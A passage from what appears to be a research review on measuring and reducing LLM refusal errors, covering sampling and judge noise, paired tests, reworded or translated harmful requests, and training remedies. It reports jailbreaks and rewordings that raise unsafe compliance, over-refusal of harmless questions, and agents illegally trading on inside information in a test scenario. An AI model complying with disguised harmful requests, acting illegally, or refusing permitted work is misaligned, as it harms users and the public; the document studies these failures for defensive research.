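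Testing many edits on many models also makes false positives more likely. If four edits with no real effect are each tested on five models at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one "significant" result is about 64%, assuming the 20 tests are independent. Noise could also explain why the same edit seems to raise refusals in one model and lower them in another.

If the shifts come from sampling noise or judging errors, they should shrink or vanish when researchers repeat the run, change the judge or enlarge the test set. Sampling noise cannot explain the largest shifts from padding. Hadeliya and colleagues tested GPT-4.1-nano on 44 tasks and found that its refusals rose from 5% to nearly 40%, a change of more than four standard errors. A ten-point shift on so few tasks could easily be due to chance.

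### The same prompt, run again

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At temperature 0, the model always takes the most likely token, but repeated runs often still give different replies because servers process requests in batches. The batch size slightly changes the rounding of numbers inside the model.

*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) ran Qwen 2.5 0.5B on the same texts alone and in batches of 32. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing, but batching them changed the most likely token at 62 of 32,640 positions, all among the 4% where the leading tokens were nearly tied. At that rate, a 300-token reply would have roughly a 43% chance of containing at least one different token, and everything after it could then differ too.

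When the wording of a model's reply changes, its decision usually stays the same. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared replies from three small models under different batch conditions. An automatic scorer recorded a changed outcome for 0.51% of the safety tests and 0.14% of the ability tests, which suggested that refusals are unusually fragile. Kadadekar then reviewed 63 apparent changes by hand and found that only 17 were real. The other 46 were scoring errors, including cases where a model had refused both times in different words. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

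When Kadadekar extended the test to 15 models, refusals no longer appeared especially fragile, since safety outcomes changed no more often than ability outcomes did. But batching does have some real effect. Of 55 candidate cases that Kadadekar reran, 22 changed on standard server software, and none changed when the software made results independent of the batch.

Random sampling has a larger effect on refusals at higher temperatures. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds (numbers that fix the random choices) at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label across its 20 replies. The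 table shows the share of prompts whose label changed between seeds when the temperature was held fixed.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Many of these changes are between refusal and partial compliance. Over all 20 replies, 24.9% of prompts changed label on average, but only 11.4% did when partial compliance counted as refusal. Judging errors also contribute. For the two models that a second judge also labelled, the share of prompts that changed label fell from 26.8% to 17.5% when Larsen kept only the replies on which both judges agreed.

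For 92.5% of prompts, a single Llama reply had the most common label among all 20 replies, though this figure is somewhat inflated because the single reply is one of the 20. At temperature 1, the most common label covered 92.6% of Llama's replies to a prompt on average, which implies that two replies to the same prompt would get different labels roughly 10% to 15% of the time. A study that compared one reply with padding to one without would see about that many labels change even if the padding had no effect. At temperature 0, 2% to 3% of labels would change.

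### The same replies, judged differently

Changing only the judge's instructions can change the measured share of harmful replies. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one reply from each of six models to each of HarmBench's 400 text requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged all the replies under 12 sets of instructions that shared one definition of harm. The measured share of harmful replies from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 points. Rewording the instructions without changing their structure or style accounted for up to 20.1 points. For GPT-4.1, the range across all 12 sets was only 2.1 points.

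The instructions also affected the models' ranking, but only in the middle. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 often changed places, while DeepSeek V3 always had the highest share of harmful replies. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment cannot show which instructions gave the right answer.

Most of the disagreement concerned copyright. The share of copyright replies judged harmful varied by 39.6 points across the 12 sets of instructions, compared with at most 5.4 points in any other category. Since copyright makes up a quarter of the requests, it could account for about ten points of the average swing of 13.4. Larsen also found copyright prompts the least stable. It is often unclear whether a paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, so a study of dangerous requests would get more reliable results by leaving copyright out.

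If a judge is equally strict with every reply, much of its error cancels when comparing two versions of a prompt. Errors that depend on the edit are more serious. Beyer and colleagues ran two widely used judges on more than five million replies and found that the gap between them varied by up to 25% across attacks and up to 24% across models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges that perform well on ordinary replies become unreliable on the distorted text that some attacks produce.

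The judge in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* labelled replies that only repeated the prompt as refusals. If padding makes a model repeat its input, such a judge will record more refusals. Another judge in the study, meant to detect successful jailbreaks, flagged 61% to 70% of replies to plain harmless requests, so it was in effect detecting any reply that was not a refusal.

### Stable averages, unstable requests

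Noise can make an effect appear where there is none, and an average can hide a real one. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests, and an edit changes its decision on 20 of the 100, as follows.

| | Refused after the edit | Answered after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused before** | 70 | 10 |
| **Answered before** | 10 | 10 |

The refusal rate is 80% before and after the edit, so a reader who saw only the rate would conclude that the edit had no effect. A paired test uses only the requests whose outcome changed, to check whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. Here 10 requests changed in each direction, so there is no evidence of an overall shift. If 15 had gone from refusal to answer and 5 the other way, the rate would have fallen to 70%, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. An unpaired test comparing 80% with 70% would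 give a probability of about 10%.

*Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* found nearly stable averages of this kind. The team rewrote 370 harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench in four ways: a paraphrase made by translating the request into another language and back, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect or hypothetical question. Five models received the same texts, including the originals, at temperature 0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each reply refused and, separately, whether it contained usable harmful content. Its judgments closely matched those of a person who labelled 185 of the replies without seeing the model's judgments. The table shows averages over the five models.

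| Form of the request | Refused | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.7% | 12.4% |
| Paraphrase | 80.9% | 11.1% |
| Chinese | 75.2% | 12.5% |
| English and Chinese mixed | 79.5% | 10.5% |
| Indirect question | 78.2% | 7.9% |

The team ran 20 paired tests of unsafe compliance, one for each combination of model and new form. Six were significant after a correction for the number of tests, and in five of them the new form made unsafe compliance rarer. The exception was GPT-4o-mini with Chinese, where the response changed from safe to unsafe for 24 requests and from unsafe to safe for two. The median test had 26 changed requests, so it could reliably detect a shift only if at least about 78% of the changes went in the same direction, and it may have missed smaller shifts.

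Refusals and harmful replies sometimes fell together, so a lower refusal rate alone does not show a loss of safety. When the requests were in Chinese, Gemini 2.5 Pro's refusal rate dropped from 71.4% to 58.6%, and its unsafe compliance also dropped, from 14.9% to 7.8%. The share of replies that neither refused nor gave usable harmful content rose from about 14% to about 34%. The team cut replies off after 256 tokens, so some may have ended before the harmful part.

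### Requests that fail at least once

Responses to individual requests were much less stable than the averages. The next table shows how often each model complied unsafely with the original request, with the worst single form, and with at least one of the five forms. The last column gives the share of XSTest's 250 safe questions that the model answered in their original form but refused in at least one other.

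| Model | Original | Worst form | At least one form | Safe questions newly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 6.0% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 7.0% | 12.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 20.5% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 14.9% | 27.8% | 10.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 18.0% |

Figures like those in the fourth column can only grow as researchers add attempts, even if they repeat the same prompt. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of agents, found that every model's failure rate rose when a failure in any of several repeated runs counted as a failure. A higher figure for five forms together than for the worst single form is therefore weak evidence on its own.

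The team measured a noise floor by sending each original request five times to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 and counting the requests that got a safe reply the first time and an unsafe one later. Neither model had any among the 370, although 98% of DeepSeek's repeated replies differed in wording. A true rate of up to 1% could still produce a count of zero. When the team sent five different forms of each request instead of five repeats, 9.2% of requests got newly unsafe replies from GPT-4o-mini and 6.2% from DeepSeek. Random variation in the replies explains almost none of the change for these two models.

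The other three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest increase, had no such control. Larsen's four models changed labels on 5% to 12% of prompts even at temperature 0, so the floor of zero measured in two models may not hold for the rest. The floor also covers only harmful requests, so the new refusals of safe questions are less certain. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) reports that two GPT-4 models refused about 95% of reworded requests, but that for 28% to 32% of the original requests, they failed on at least one of 25 rewordings. It reports no repeated runs of the same wording for comparison.

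Failures in different forms overlapped more than chance would predict. If each form had failed on its own random selection of requests, 26% to 58% of requests would have failed at least once, depending on the model, but only 12% to 28% did. Some requests are therefore close to the boundary between refusal and compliance in every form, while others fail only in a particular one.

These results cover rewording and translation, not padding or layout. The judge rated indirect questions as keeping the original intent in only 82.4% of cases, so their low rate of harmful replies comes partly from milder requests.

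### An agent offered inside information

Some effects of presentation are far too large to be noise. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) used a published scenario in which a model acts as a stock trader and can illegally trade on inside information. They changed the names of the company, manager, AI system, stock and tools, as well as the formatting and wording, but kept the decision the model faced the same. They ran each version 300 times on seven models at temperature 0.7.

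Llama 3.3 70B traded illegally in 0% to 88.7% of runs, depending on the version of the prompt. The gap between the best and worst versions was 71.3 points for Mistral Small, 70.7 for DeepSeek V3.1 and 48.7 for Qwen3 235B. Results varied by 3 to 10 points across six batches of 300 runs with an unchanged prompt. If that is the difference between the highest and lowest batches, chance alone would produce about as much. Changing the temperature had a larger effect than repeating the runs, raising DeepSeek's rate from 5.3% at 0 to 53.3% at 0.6.

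These figures measure violations, and an agent can avoid violating the law without refusing anything, for example by overlooking the tip or deciding to wait. The results therefore show that presentation can change a consequential decision, but not that it changed a refusal.

Wording edits had a larger effect than formatting edits. Libert and colleagues measured the effect of each type of edit with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no relation between version and outcome) to 1. For two versions with equal numbers of runs, a V of 0.2 would correspond to violation rates of, for example, 40% and 60%, and a V of 0.53 to about 23% and 77%. Across the four models that sometimes violated, V was above 0.53 for wording and between 0.20 and 0.25 for formatting and the company's name. But the wording edits also changed more of the text, and larger changes tended to have larger effects, so the comparison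 does not establish that formatting matters less than wording for edits of the same size.

Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B committed no violations in 27,000 trials. They may be robust to changes in presentation, or they may have learned to recognise this scenario, which researchers published in 2024. Libert and colleagues can't tell which, because every version kept the scenario's structure. They also tested nine models on three new dilemmas where either choice was defensible. Paraphrasing shifted each model's decisions by at least 46 points in the worst case. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a later model from the same family as Claude 4 Sonnet, had a worst-case shift of 99 points.

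### A shift that survives a second run and a second judge

The blank-image experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to showing that a change that adds no meaning can cause a real shift. When they repeated the runs with and without the image, the size of the shift in the criterion changed by at most 0.05 in 14 of 15 settings and by 0.08 in the other. The clear shifts in their main results ranged from 0.09 to 0.95, and 16 of those 17 shifts remained clear after a correction for testing 22 settings.

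A second judge, from a different company, agreed with the first on 95.3% of nearly 86,000 replies. The shifts calculated from the two judges' labels correlated at 0.99, and the judges agreed on the direction of every shift that was clear under both. Neither chance nor the choice of judge plausibly explains this effect.

Neither the second judge's labels nor the repeated runs covered prompts with filler text. Filler moved the criterion by at least 0.20 in 12 of the 22 settings, and 0.20 is more than twice the largest difference between repeated runs with the image. Most of those shifts are probably real, but the judge could have inflated some of them if its errors depend on filler.

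### What a sound test needs

A sound test compares the same requests with and without the edit and collects several replies to each version. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model refuses request i as written, and qᵢ the probability that it refuses the edited version. The shift in the refusal rate is the average of qᵢ − pᵢ. With n requests and k replies to each version, the variance of the estimate is roughly

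(V + 2W/k) / n

where V is how much the true shift varies between requests, and W is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the randomness within a single request (assuming the edit leaves that randomness about the same). Extra replies reduce only the second term. If an edit affects some requests strongly and others not at all, only more requests will make the estimate precise.

Larsen's figures for Llama at temperature 1 imply that 2W is at most about 0.10 to 0.15. If an edit has no effect, the shift measured on 100 requests with one reply to each version would then have a standard error of 3 to 4 points. Five replies to each version would reduce it to about 1.5 points. The test should use the same temperature that users get, since a test at temperature 0 misses most of the variation they encounter.

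Researchers need to run each unedited prompt as many times as there are edited versions, so that they have a fair comparison when counting requests that switch between refusal and answer at least once. Repeats also help when researchers select requests that a model refused once and then add padding. Some of these requests will get an answer only because the first refusal happened by chance. To guard against this, Jordan drew four new replies to every refused request outside the clearly harmful group before going further.

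The test also needs harmful and harmless requests on the same topics. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* tested three training stages of one model on 100 requests of each kind, in an unusual text format. Between the first stage and the last, refusals of harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change small enough to be chance. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%, so the gap grew from 20 to 46 points. A test with only harmful requests would have shown no improvement, or a slight decline. Ordinary tasks with the same edit, like Kadadekar's ability tests, would show whether the edit also damages performance in general.

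To hide which version of the prompt produced a reply, researchers should give the judge only the original request, without the padding, and the reply, and should mix replies to both versions in random order. The judge should have a separate label for replies that neither refuse nor help, such as repeated or garbled text. Beyer and colleagues recommend checking a sample of the judge's labels by hand for every new attack or defence, for example 100 replies. For padding, half of that sample should come from each version of the prompt. If the judge mislabels 2% of answers as refusals without padding and 10% with it, a model that never refuses will appear to refuse eight percentage points more often with padding.

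## Whether over-refusal and harmful compliance can be reduced together

Retraining a model to refuse more accurately also provides evidence about why it made mistakes. If retraining only moves the threshold for refusing, it should reduce over-refusal only by increasing harmful compliance, or the reverse, and leave d′, the measure of how well the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, unchanged. If the model refuses because of accidental cues, removing a cue should reduce over-refusal without increasing harmful compliance, and d′ should rise. It should also rise if the model recognises harm and training strengthens the link from recognition to refusal. A rise in d′ is therefore evidence against a pure threshold shift, but it doesn't show which of the other two explanations is right.

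Two remedies from earlier sections suggest that d′ can rise. One trains the model on harmless remnants of harmful requests, and the other optimises a safety prompt. Newer studies test more directly which part of the training matters.

### Stock refusals and reasons in the training data

Safety training data usually pairs a harmful request with a stock apology followed by reasons for refusing. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested what models learn from each part. They fine-tuned the base versions of four open models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests. They kept the requests the same and used a language model to rewrite the responses to contain only the apology, only the reasons, or both. In a fourth version, the reasons followed a fixed neutral opening ("Thank you for asking!"), and in a fifth, they followed one of 15 differently worded refusals.

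The table shows how often the models then refused 550 harmless but alarming-sounding requests from XSTest and a similar set.

| Model | Reasons only | Stock refusal and reasons | Neutral opening and reasons | Varied refusals and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 60% | 55% | 45% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 48% | 48% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32% | 52% | 45% | 52% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 29% | 53% | 35% | 45% |

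Training on reasons alone reduced over-refusal by 20 to 25 points compared with the usual format. Some of that gap may come from the judge, which, for harmless requests, counted any reply containing an apology or disclaimer as a refusal, even if the model went on to answer. This would inflate the measured over-refusal rate of a model that had learned to open with an apology.

The neutral opening avoids this problem, because thanking the user is neither an apology nor a disclaimer. It still raised over-refusal by 20 points in Llama and 24 in Mistral, though by only 6 in Qwen. So using the same wording each time seems to matter, as well as what the wording says. Kim and Kim added the phrase only to the safety responses, which distinguished them from the ordinary answers. A model can learn to produce such an opening whenever a request contains an alarming word, and then continue as the safety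 examples did. Adding the opening to the ordinary answers too would test this, since it would no longer distinguish the two.

In a second experiment, Kim and Kim added the stock refusal only to responses whose requests contained one chosen word, such as "steal", and left the other safety responses with only reasons. Averaged over five words and four models, compliance with harmless requests containing the chosen word fell by about 17 points, compared with about 6 for requests containing the other words. There were only 50 requests per word and model, but the direction was the same in all 20 combinations of word and model. The learned-cue view mostly lacks this kind of evidence, in which researchers create the cue in the training data and then find its effect in the refusals.

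Response length does not explain the result. Reasons cut to one sentence were about as long as a stock refusal but kept nearly all of the benefit. More data did not help either, since increasing the number of safety examples from 256 to 2,048 raised Llama's over-refusal from 54% to 82% when it was trained on stock refusals alone. When it was trained on reasons alone, over-refusal stayed at about a third.

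### Whether discriminability rose

Kim and Kim also measured harmful compliance on two sets of plain harmful requests and four harder sets that include jailbreak-style prompts. The next table compares the usual format with reasons alone. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates, with the two plain sets weighted by size and the four harder sets averaged.

| Model | Plain harmful requests answered | d′, plain sets | Harder harmful requests answered | d′, harder sets |
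|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0% → 2.6% | 1.8 → 2.3 | 21% → 20% | 0.6 → 1.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% → 4.3% | 2.4 → 2.4 | 16% → 15% | 1.0 → 1.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.3% → 0.5% | 2.2 → 3.1 | 14% → 13% | 1.0 → 1.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.0% → 3.0% | 2.0 → 2.4 | 16% → 15% | 0.9 → 1.6 |

On the plain sets, only Mistral's threshold for refusing seems to have shifted, since its d′ stayed the same while c rose from about −1.2 to −0.5. But the models answered so few plain harmful requests that a handful of replies can change d′ noticeably. On the harder sets, which leave more room for change, d′ rose by 0.6 to 0.7 in all four models, while c rose by 0.2 to 0.3. The models became less inclined to refuse and better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, though the judge's strictness about apologies may account for part of the gain.

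Varying the wording of the refusals worked less reliably. It raised Llama's d′ on the plain sets from 1.8 to about 2.2, but lowered Mistral's from 2.4 to 1.6 and Gemma's from 2.2 to 1.5, because Mistral and Gemma then answered more harmful requests.

### Strengthening the harm and refusal signals together

*HARC* describes a training method meant to link a model's harm and refusal signals, so that the model refuses when it detects harm. The team computed a direction for each signal from 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, at the same two prompt positions that Zhao and colleagues had used. They computed a second pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of the reply, because the harm signal often reappeared as a model wrote a harmful answer, even if a jailbreak had suppressed it in the prompt.

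Let p_harm and p_ref be the alignment of the model's activations with the two directions. For a harmful request, training reduces

max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

which reaches zero only when both alignments are at least 0.5. For a harmless request, it reduces

max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

which reaches zero when neither alignment is positive. The same terms apply to the reply. Two more terms teach the model to write refusals to harmful requests and keep its answers to harmless ones close to those of the original model.

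These sums do not make one signal trigger the other. Training links them indirectly by raising both on the same requests, and the two directions became more closely aligned in the trained layers. The method could therefore also work by improving recognition itself, so its success is not specific evidence that the link between the signals was weak.

The team tested the models with four kinds of jailbreak and with harmless questions from XSTest. A judge rated each reply to a jailbreak from 1 to 5, and the attack score is the average rating rescaled to between 0 and 1. The d′ and c values below are approximate because they treat this score as if it were a share of replies.

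| Model | Attack score | Harmless questions refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 → 0.09 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 1.4 → 3.1 | 0.5 → 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.63 → 0.13 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 1.0 → 3.1 | 0.8 → 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.62 → 0.06 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 1.4 → 3.0 | 1.0 → 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.52 → 0.15 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.6 → 2.9 | 1.4 → 0.4 |

Over-refusal and harmful compliance both fell in the two smaller models, and their average score on five tests of general ability hardly changed (from 0.668 to 0.670 for Llama and from 0.714 to 0.717 for Qwen). In the larger Qwen model, most of the change was a lower criterion, meaning that it refused harmful and harmless requests alike more readily. On a second set of harmless requests, that model's refusal rate rose from 2.7% to 14.8%, and the larger Llama model's rose from 2.0% to 7.4%. The paper describes over-refusal at this size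 as close to its original level, which understates the increase.

Simpler training on the same data mostly shifted the threshold for refusing. When the team only taught the smaller Llama model to write refusals, its attack score fell to 0.16, but it refused 23.9% of the harmless questions. Its d′ rose only from 1.4 to 1.7, while c fell from 0.5 to −0.1. Preference training lowered the attack score further, to 0.07, but the model then refused 48.8% of the harmless questions (d′ 1.5, c −0.7).

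The coupling terms account for only part of the difference. The team added the terms one at a time and tested each version on three of the attacks. Teaching refusals alone gave the smaller Llama model a d′ of about 1.6. Also keeping its harmless answers close to the original model's raised d′ to 2.2, mainly by cutting over-refusal from 23.9% to 6.5%. Adding coupling then raised it to 3.0, mainly by lowering the attack score. For Qwen, the three d′ values were 0.9, 1.6 and 2.9.

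These d′ values also measure how well a model separates jailbroken harmful requests from plain harmless ones, so a model that refused anything resembling a jailbreak would score well. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows this kind of over-refusal in models with 8 billion parameters. After training on difficult jailbreaks, they refused 32% to 36% of plain harmless prompts but 74% to 84% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak.

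The remedy there was to mix in harmless prompts in the same style. Refusals of such prompts fell to between 30% and 51%, while attack success rose from 2.1% to 5.1% with one way of choosing the jailbreaks and from 3.1% to 7.9% with the other. Any values within the published ranges imply that the model got better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones (a higher d′) and also became less ready to refuse (a higher criterion). This fits the view that models learn style as a cue for refusal, since the style stops predicting refusal once it also appears with helpful answers.

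### Safety data in the style of the task

Training on harmless instructions can create the opposite cue, one that makes a model comply. Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions that asked for a list or a poem, then put 2,134 harmful requests into several styles. Harmful compliance rose after any of this training, but most when the requested style matched the training style. Asking for a list in different words also had a marked effect, so the model had learned more than a fixed phrase.

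Their remedy, SafeStyle, adds 50 safety examples written in the same style as the fine-tuning data. They tested it with 10,000 instructions in each of six styles. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of harmful requests that succeeded on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with before fine-tuning.

| Style | No safety examples | Safety examples in their original styles | Safety examples in the matching style |
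|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code function | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Matching the style mattered a great deal for poems and legal documents but hardly at all for lists. For a model trained on legal documents, the matching examples did little better than the others when the harmful requests were in their original wording (−0.9 against −0.5 points). This fits the idea that the examples mainly stop a particular style from acting as a cue to comply.

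Xiao and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so d′ and c cannot be calculated. A drop of 34 points below the starting level could mean that the model recognises harmful requests better in Shakespearean English, or that it has become reluctant to answer any request that sounds alarming in that style, whether or not it is harmful. The model still answered ordinary instructions well in each style, which rules out blanket refusal. But ordinary instructions rarely sound alarming, so they would not reveal the kind of over-refusal that XSTest measures.

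Later studies suggest there may be a trade-off. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) added five copies of 47 refusal examples to harmless multilingual training data and compared the result with SafeGrad, another repair method. Adding the examples reduced harmful answers in Korean by 2.7 points more than SafeGrad did, but over-refusal in English was 5.2 points higher. The automatic judge may also have scored answers as safer because they contained explicit refusal phrases, not because they were less harmful. *DataRx* (2026) reports that more safety data generally improved safety and raised over-refusal in three models, although more examples from one noisy dataset made safety worse.

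Harmless training also weakens refusal for reasons other than style. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) compared random sets of 100 harmless examples with sets whose training updates conflicted least with safety. In one case, choosing the low-conflict examples reduced attack success from 83.0% to 54.2%. Attack success stayed above 52% in every case, so even well-chosen harmless examples disrupted refusal. Matching the style of the safety data addresses one cause of the damage, but general drift from the original model may remain.

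### Remedies and padded prompts

None of these experiments tested a remedy with padding or long inputs. Kim and Kim varied the length of the training responses, not of the prompts. The *HARC* team used jailbreaks to vary how harmful requests were framed. Xiao and colleagues tested position only by placing the phrase that asks for a list or poem before or after the rest of a short request, and found little difference. A higher d′ on short prompts does not show that the improvement would persist with 100,000 tokens of filler. On the disruption view, the improvement might be lost along with the model's other abilities.

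The weakest result in *HARC* suggests when such a remedy would help. One of the four attacks disguises requests as programming tasks, and the models' activations for these prompts resembled those for harmless ones. Training reduced this attack's score only from 0.35 to 0.29 in the smaller Llama model and from 0.42 to 0.34 in the smaller Qwen model. The method can only strengthen a signal for harm that is already there. It should therefore restore refusals if padding weakens only refusal and leaves that signal intact, but it should help much less if padding damages the signal. Llama 3.1 8B would again be a good model for testing this, since the method has already worked on it with short prompts.

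Consistency training targets stability more directly. The developer records the model's response to a plain prompt, then trains it to respond the same way to that prompt with something irrelevant added. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses 100 harmful requests and jailbroken versions of them to teach the model to refuse both. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), matching the model's outputs defended better against jailbreaks, while matching its internal activations barely changed how often it refused harmless requests.

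Padded prompts would suit this method because filler is easy to produce and doesn't change the correct response. The training set would need harmless requests as well as harmful ones, or the model could learn to treat filler as a reason to refuse. Even then, the method trains the model to repeat whatever it does with the plain prompt, including its mistakes. It could raise d′ with padding to its level without padding, but a model that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process would learn to refuse when the request is padded too. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) cites evidence that such training can make existing misalignment worse.
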